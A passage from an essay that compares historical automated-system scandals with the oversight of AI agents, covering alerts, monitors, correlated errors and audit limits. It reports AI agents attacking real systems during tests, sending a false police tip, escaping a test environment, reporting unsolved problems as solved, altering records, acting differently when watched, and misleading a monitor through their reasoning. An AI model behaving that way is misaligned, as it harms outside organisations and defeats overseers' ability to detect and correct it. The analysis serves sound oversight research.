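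The Act will also not cover many systems like those in earlier sections, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A modern version of Michigan's fraud system would probably be covered if it used a trained model, but not if it used simple averaging. The building firm's payment agent does use an AI model, but paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so even after December 2027 the firm would probably have no duty under the high-risk rules to have anyone check for a second payment of £1,840.

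## What the cases share, and how far they predict failures in overseeing AI agents

Whether the building firm finds its second payment of £1,840 depends on who loses the money, how closely anyone checks, whether the person who gets a warning can act on it, and who holds the records. The same factors mattered in the older cases. The times in the table run from the earliest known error to when the operator accepted that it had a general problem.

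| Case | Error | Loss bearer | First signal | Who recognised the problem | Time until the operator acknowledged it | What forced correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cash machines | Withdrawals the customer did not make | Customers | Complaints | Customers, then their lawyers | At least 8 years | A group lawsuit, and only in part |
| Self-checkout | Goods leaving unpaid | Shops | Missing stock | University researchers | Unknown | Nothing; some shops acted on their own figures |
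| Dollar General's prices | Till price above shelf price | Customers | Unknown | Shoppers and state inspectors | It admits only occasional discrepancies | Lawsuits, still running |
| Wells Fargo | Legal fees set too high | Borrowers | Unknown | The bank | Over 8 years | Unknown |
| Horizon | False shortfalls | Subpostmasters | Reports from branches | Subpostmasters and Fujitsu's support staff | About 20 years | A lawsuit by 555 people |
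| Michigan's MiDAS | Averaged pay and unanswered letters treated as fraud | Claimants | Unknown | Agency staff and claimants' lawyers | 22 months to the shutdown, over 3 years to a full review | Lawsuits and federal pressure |
| Robodebt | Averaged pay treated as debt | Benefit recipients | Legal advice before the launch | Lawyers, frontline staff and a tribunal | Over 4 years | A class action and a court ruling |
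| Carer's Allowance alerts | Overpayments left to grow | Carers | Automatic alerts | Internal auditors | Up to 9 years | An independent review |
| Carer's Allowance averaging | Uneven pay not averaged | Carers | Unknown | The independent review | Over 10 years | The same review |
| Medicaid renewals | Eligible people dropped | Families | Big gaps between states' renewal rates | A federal team of engineers | Unknown, because nobody knows when it began | A federal order |
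| Claude's break-ins | Attacks on real computer systems during tests | The organisations attacked | Another company's disclosure | Anthropic | Up to 8 months | Anthropic's own search |
| Claude's false police tip | An invented lead on a murder | Nobody, because a spam filter stopped it | The agent's own records | Anthropic | 81 days | Anthropic's own review |

The two AI cases have the shortest known times, but the comparison is biased in AI companies' favor. Capable agents are so new that none of their errors could have lasted as long as Horizon's, and any errors that are still silent are missing from the table.

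### Errors that other people pay for

An operator can fail to find an error even when it pays for it. Retailers bore the losses from self-checkout and held all the records, yet some had run thousands of machines without collecting any useful data on those losses. California's Medicaid programme likewise kept covering about 175,000 people it should have removed, at public expense.

Who bears the losses seems to matter more after somebody has found the error. Fujitsu managed the consequences of the Callendar Square fault for five years before it installed a fix, and government lawyers had warned about Robodebt before it began. In both cases other people bore the losses, and it took a lawsuit to establish that the system was at fault. Retailers that measured their own losses could add prompts and exit gates, or remove machines, without a lawsuit. Michigan is a partial exception, because the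 agency stopped its automatic findings in under two years even though claimants bore the loss. American banks are another, because the law made them pay for phantom withdrawals but they spent less on protecting PINs than British banks did.

This conclusion is tentative because retailers are the only operators in the table that clearly bore the losses from their own errors. If it holds for AI agents, companies will be slow to find errors no matter who bears the losses, and slow to correct known errors when the losses fall on outsiders.

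The evidence so far supports the first half. Anthropic held the transcript of its January break-in for about seven months before anyone recognised what it showed. Anthropic acknowledges that it began looking for such incidents in July only because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The second half doesn't fit, because within about a month Anthropic had paused some tests and built a monitor that could block this kind of behaviour, even though outsiders had borne the harm. But Anthropic had less to give up than Robodebt's managers, who would have had to forgo savings the government had already announced. A better test would be an agent error that a company could fix only by withdrawing a profitable product.

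### Checks that reassure too much

Several operators had checked their systems but trusted the results too much. Partial audits found errors in 2.88% of self-checkout baskets, while one grocer that rescanned everything found them in 43.4%. Wells Fargo's first review missed more than a quarter of the customers the bank later counted. Texas declared that its Medicaid renewals complied with the rules, but federal officials later found that about 100,000 eligible people there had lost coverage through other errors.

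Price inspections are the exception. An inspector checks perhaps 100 labels in a shop with thousands and knows nothing about the software, but these inspections have exposed thousands of failing shops because the label shows the correct price. Horizon's double-entry check could cover every transaction, but it could not detect a cash delivery that the software had recorded twice on both sides of the accounts. A subpostmaster could detect the error by counting the cash in the drawer. How much a check covers therefore matters less than whether it uses information from outside the system.

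The same should be true of agents, and *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives an example. An agent that combines two tables can accidentally pair every row of one with every row of the other. With 2,000 orders and 500 customers, that makes a million rows. The result is a valid table with plausible column names, so the paper argues that no AI model examining its own output would flag it, while a simple rule that counts rows would catch it immediately. "No model" is probably too strong, since a model could count rows too if someone thought to tell it to.

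Recent experience with agents fits this pattern well. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed. It had never tried a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. During evaluations, it monitored some high-risk work in real time but generally ran automatic reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

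Outside reviews can be shallow too. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's separate investigation of the break-ins has much better access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement for that investigation initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

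### Alerts without anyone to act on them

Alerts worked where people had both the time and the power to respond. Fujitsu's staff read the report on mismatched transfers every morning, and the Post Office could correct a branch's accounts. Michigan's director could switch off the state's system, and her staff told her it was finding fraud too often. In other cases, the time or the power was missing. The Department for Work and Pensions left about half of its alerts about carers uninvestigated. Warnings from the banks' security modules usually reached nobody, and Robodebt's compliance officers could report the problem but not stop the letters.

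Companies that oversee agents are therefore likely to run into trouble when alerts arrive faster than people can judge them. This has already happened at Anthropic. A model is trained on many artificial tasks, called environments, and a badly designed environment can reward it for cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to review each environment that automatic monitors flagged, and some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems. Anthropic could stop making environments while it caught up, but DWP could not pause carers' wages.

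The delay was different in a case at OpenAI, where most of it came after a person began reviewing the alert. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to the company's account of the case, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. OpenAI's newer stop takes 35 seconds, but it would not have shortened the time it took to decide to stop the run.

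More sensitive monitors won't necessarily help. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested AI models as monitors and found that those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate correlation of −0.54. Telling monitors to provide evidence helped them catch safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms.

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who read the alerts. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces eight correct alerts and about 500 false ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time. False alarms similarly led shop managers to switch off the scales in self-checkout machines.

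### Complaints against the operator's own records

British banks disbelieved customers, the Post Office disbelieved subpostmasters, and Tennessee rejected claims that a letter never arrived. In each case the operator held the records that could have settled the dispute. People did better when they had a record of their own or the law favoured them. A shopper can point to the price label. At Dalmellington, where Horizon printed a receipt for each false entry, the Post Office corrected the full £24,000. Dorothy Judd had a letter from her employer, and she won before a judge who refused to presume that the machine was right.

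This predicts that people harmed by an agent will struggle to prove it when only a company holds the agent's logs. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 don't test that prediction, because the victims mostly hadn't noticed anything. The Philadelphia police, for example, didn't have to persuade Anthropic that its agent had sent the false tip, because Anthropic told them.

Public Law Project, a charity, has applied the lessons of Horizon to government AI. It argues that people cannot contest an automated decision unless they know that an automated system was involved, so it wants public bodies to have a legal duty to tell them. Subpostmasters at least knew that the shortfalls came from Horizon's figures. DWP already uses machine learning to flag possible benefit fraud, and has admitted that its ability to check the models for bias is "limited" because it collects too little data on characteristics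 such as race and disability.

### An error that may not happen twice

When Horizon doubled an entry that a subpostmaster was trying to reverse, Fujitsu could reproduce the fault and correct it within six weeks. An AI agent's failure may be harder to reproduce, because the agent may get the same task right the next time. If it fails 3% of the time, someone who reruns the task ten times has a 74% chance (0.97^10) of seeing no failure, and may decide that the person who complained was mistaken.

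A single test can conceal how inconsistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly, and they could produce a right answer in every family. But they averaged only 85.8% when scored on whether they were right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, which matters for agents that work from screenshots.

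These are probably not typical failure rates for easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also left out tasks with tools, in order to measure the model alone.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) comes closer to an agent's work. Its 467 tasks require a series of calls to other software, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Nineteen models attempted each task five times. Each model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but between 42% and 86% all five times. The leading models were fairly steady, with scores that fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed every time, compared with 26.3 points for the small model GPT-5.4 mini.

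So inconsistency is mainly a problem with cheaper models, which companies have good reason to use for routine work. As agents become more consistent, the errors that remain will behave more like faults in ordinary software and recur whenever the same conditions do. That would make them easier to reproduce, but it would also remove a useful warning. If an agent's errors are random, running it twice and comparing the answers will expose many of them. A till with the wrong price in its database gives the same wrong answer every time. (Running an agent twice is also a bad idea if its task is to pay an invoice.)

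Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that traditional software engineering already has suitable methods for this, if testers specify who will use the model and how. He distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a service will fail. Typical tasks are good for estimating the failure rate but may reveal few unknown faults. For the building firm, that would mean testing the agent on a normal month of invoices to estimate its error rate, and separately sending it reminders, duplicates and credit notes to find faults.

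### Actions in many places, and unreliable explanations

Horizon's errors stayed within the accounts of the Post Office and its branches. In the most serious of the Claude incidents, the agent used a free email service and a public library of Python software to reach 15 outside systems. It then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Each organisation could see only the part that involved its own systems. Only someone who knew the parts were connected could have reconciled the records.

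An agent may also act differently when it appears to be under observation. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about this incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if it was told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its assessment is limited because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour at work. Dollar General could also have behaved better during inspections, but inspectors could make test purchases without identifying themselves. Disguising a test of an agent is harder when it requires a convincing imitation of the whole internet.

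In the older cases, software produced the wrong figures, but the misleading explanations came from people. Robodebt's managers misled the Ombudsman, and the Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was reliable. An AI agent can produce both the wrong result and the misleading explanation. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model may recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript, though these can't show how often this happens.

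These explanations can mislead a monitor as well as a person. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the break-ins. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests, but the company built them after it knew what to look for.

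For now, agents seem bad at hiding what they have done. Rein says recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He expects that to change. He wants companies to treat an agent's output as untrusted and to protect the systems that record it as carefully as any other critical security system. Horizon's records needed that protection too, since Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

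### Better records, and a monitor for every action

In other respects, agents are easier to oversee than the older systems. Even if the Post Office had wanted to help Lee Castleton, he could not have found out why Horizon showed a shortfall unless someone at Fujitsu searched the underlying data. An agent usually leaves a list of its steps, often with reasons in ordinary language. The reasons may be wrong, but the list gives an investigator somewhere to start.

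Other AI models can also read every log, which no institution in the older cases could have afforded to pay people to do. An auditor who checked 100 of the water company's bills a month would need more than eight years, on average, to find one double charge. A monitor that read all one million bills and recognised only 40% of the 100 errors would find about 40 in the first month. Checking every bill removes the sampling problem, but the monitor would still miss errors it can't recognise.

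That question is harder if the agent and its monitor tend to make the same mistakes. A standard way to measure this, called error consistency, starts with how often two models would agree by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Error consistency is

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

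where *c*_obs is how often they are actually both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the rate expected by chance. If the two models agree on 91% of cases, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of cases instead of 1%. A second model that should have caught 90% of the first one's errors catches only 45%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They then had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's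 Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported a similar result, and found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer. A company that checks its agents with its own models therefore probably gets a worse check than another developer's models could provide.

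Buying the monitor from a competitor would help with some failures, but not all. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models from different families all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. On more than half of the counting items, all eight failed. These figures predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra to the test. If an agent miscounts the boxes in a delivery photograph, several AI monitors could accept the wrong count. This would resemble the states each misreading the Medicaid rule, except that comparing the monitors' results would not reveal an outlier.

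These studies used exam questions and pictures, and two of the three date from 2025, so they can't show how often a current monitor misses a harmful action for the same reason the agent took it. The monitor that accepted Claude's claim of a simulation is more direct evidence, but it is only one case. It is probably safest to combine AI monitors with checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a row count or a comparison of payments with deliveries.

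### Do famous scandals make oversight look worse than it is?

A list of silent failures will make checks look useless. Suppose routine checks catch 980 of every 1,000 faults and all the well-known cases come from the other 20. Every case in the table would then involve a failed check, even though the checks caught 98% of faults.

The price inspections partly balance the other cases, because inspectors visited shops whether or not there had been a scandal. In the 1998 study, 96.65% of prices were right, shops passed 71% of the completed inspections, and the errors were nearly as likely to favour the customer as the shop. Even in Horizon, automatic checks helped to find ten of the 29 faults in the 2019 judgment, and they probably caught others that never reached the court.

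The objection is right about frequency. We can't conclude from these cases that overseers usually miss errors, or use them to estimate how many agents are failing unnoticed. The cases are better evidence of what happens to an error after it gets past routine checks, and on that question the less famous examples are not much more reassuring. Inspectors caught wrong prices at Dollar General for years without getting the company to fix the cause. Fujitsu's nightly report caught duplicated transfers for five years, then stopped while the fault was still there.

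The table is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out failures that nobody has found. AI companies' lists of incidents have the same gap. Anthropic's list is long partly because it searched 481 million transcripts, so a company with nothing to report may be safer or may not have looked.

### Writers who make the comparison

Moynihan draws lessons for AI from Robodebt, mainly because of how governments use automation. Automation appeals to them because it saves on staff, but the staff they remove or ignore are often the people who would have reported the errors. Moynihan recommends trying a system on a small scale first, and requiring a second review whenever it automatically decides to take something away. He doesn't oppose automation, and gives automatic Medicaid renewal as an example of how it can help people. The example is fair despite the household error, because the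 families who lost cover were mostly those the software had failed to renew automatically.

His argument applies most directly to agents that make decisions about the public. A shopper who uses an agent to find a cheap flight has no savings target to meet and has good reason to want its mistakes reported, but may not have the time or knowledge to find them.

In *Ironies of Agentic AI*, Reinbold applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and accepts most of it, including that people will lose the skills they need to step in and that an agent may compensate for a developing failure until it is too late. But Reinbold thinks monitoring AI is "qualitatively different" from monitoring older automation. Traditional software carries out a task in a fixed way, while an agent decides how to do it in surroundings that keep changing, which makes it hard to write rules for acceptable behaviour in advance.

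This is a strong reason to doubt that a list of forbidden actions will be enough, but a much weaker reason to doubt older methods that look only at results. An accountant who compares the building firm's payments with its deliveries will find two payments for one load of timber, no matter how the agent decided to make the second payment.
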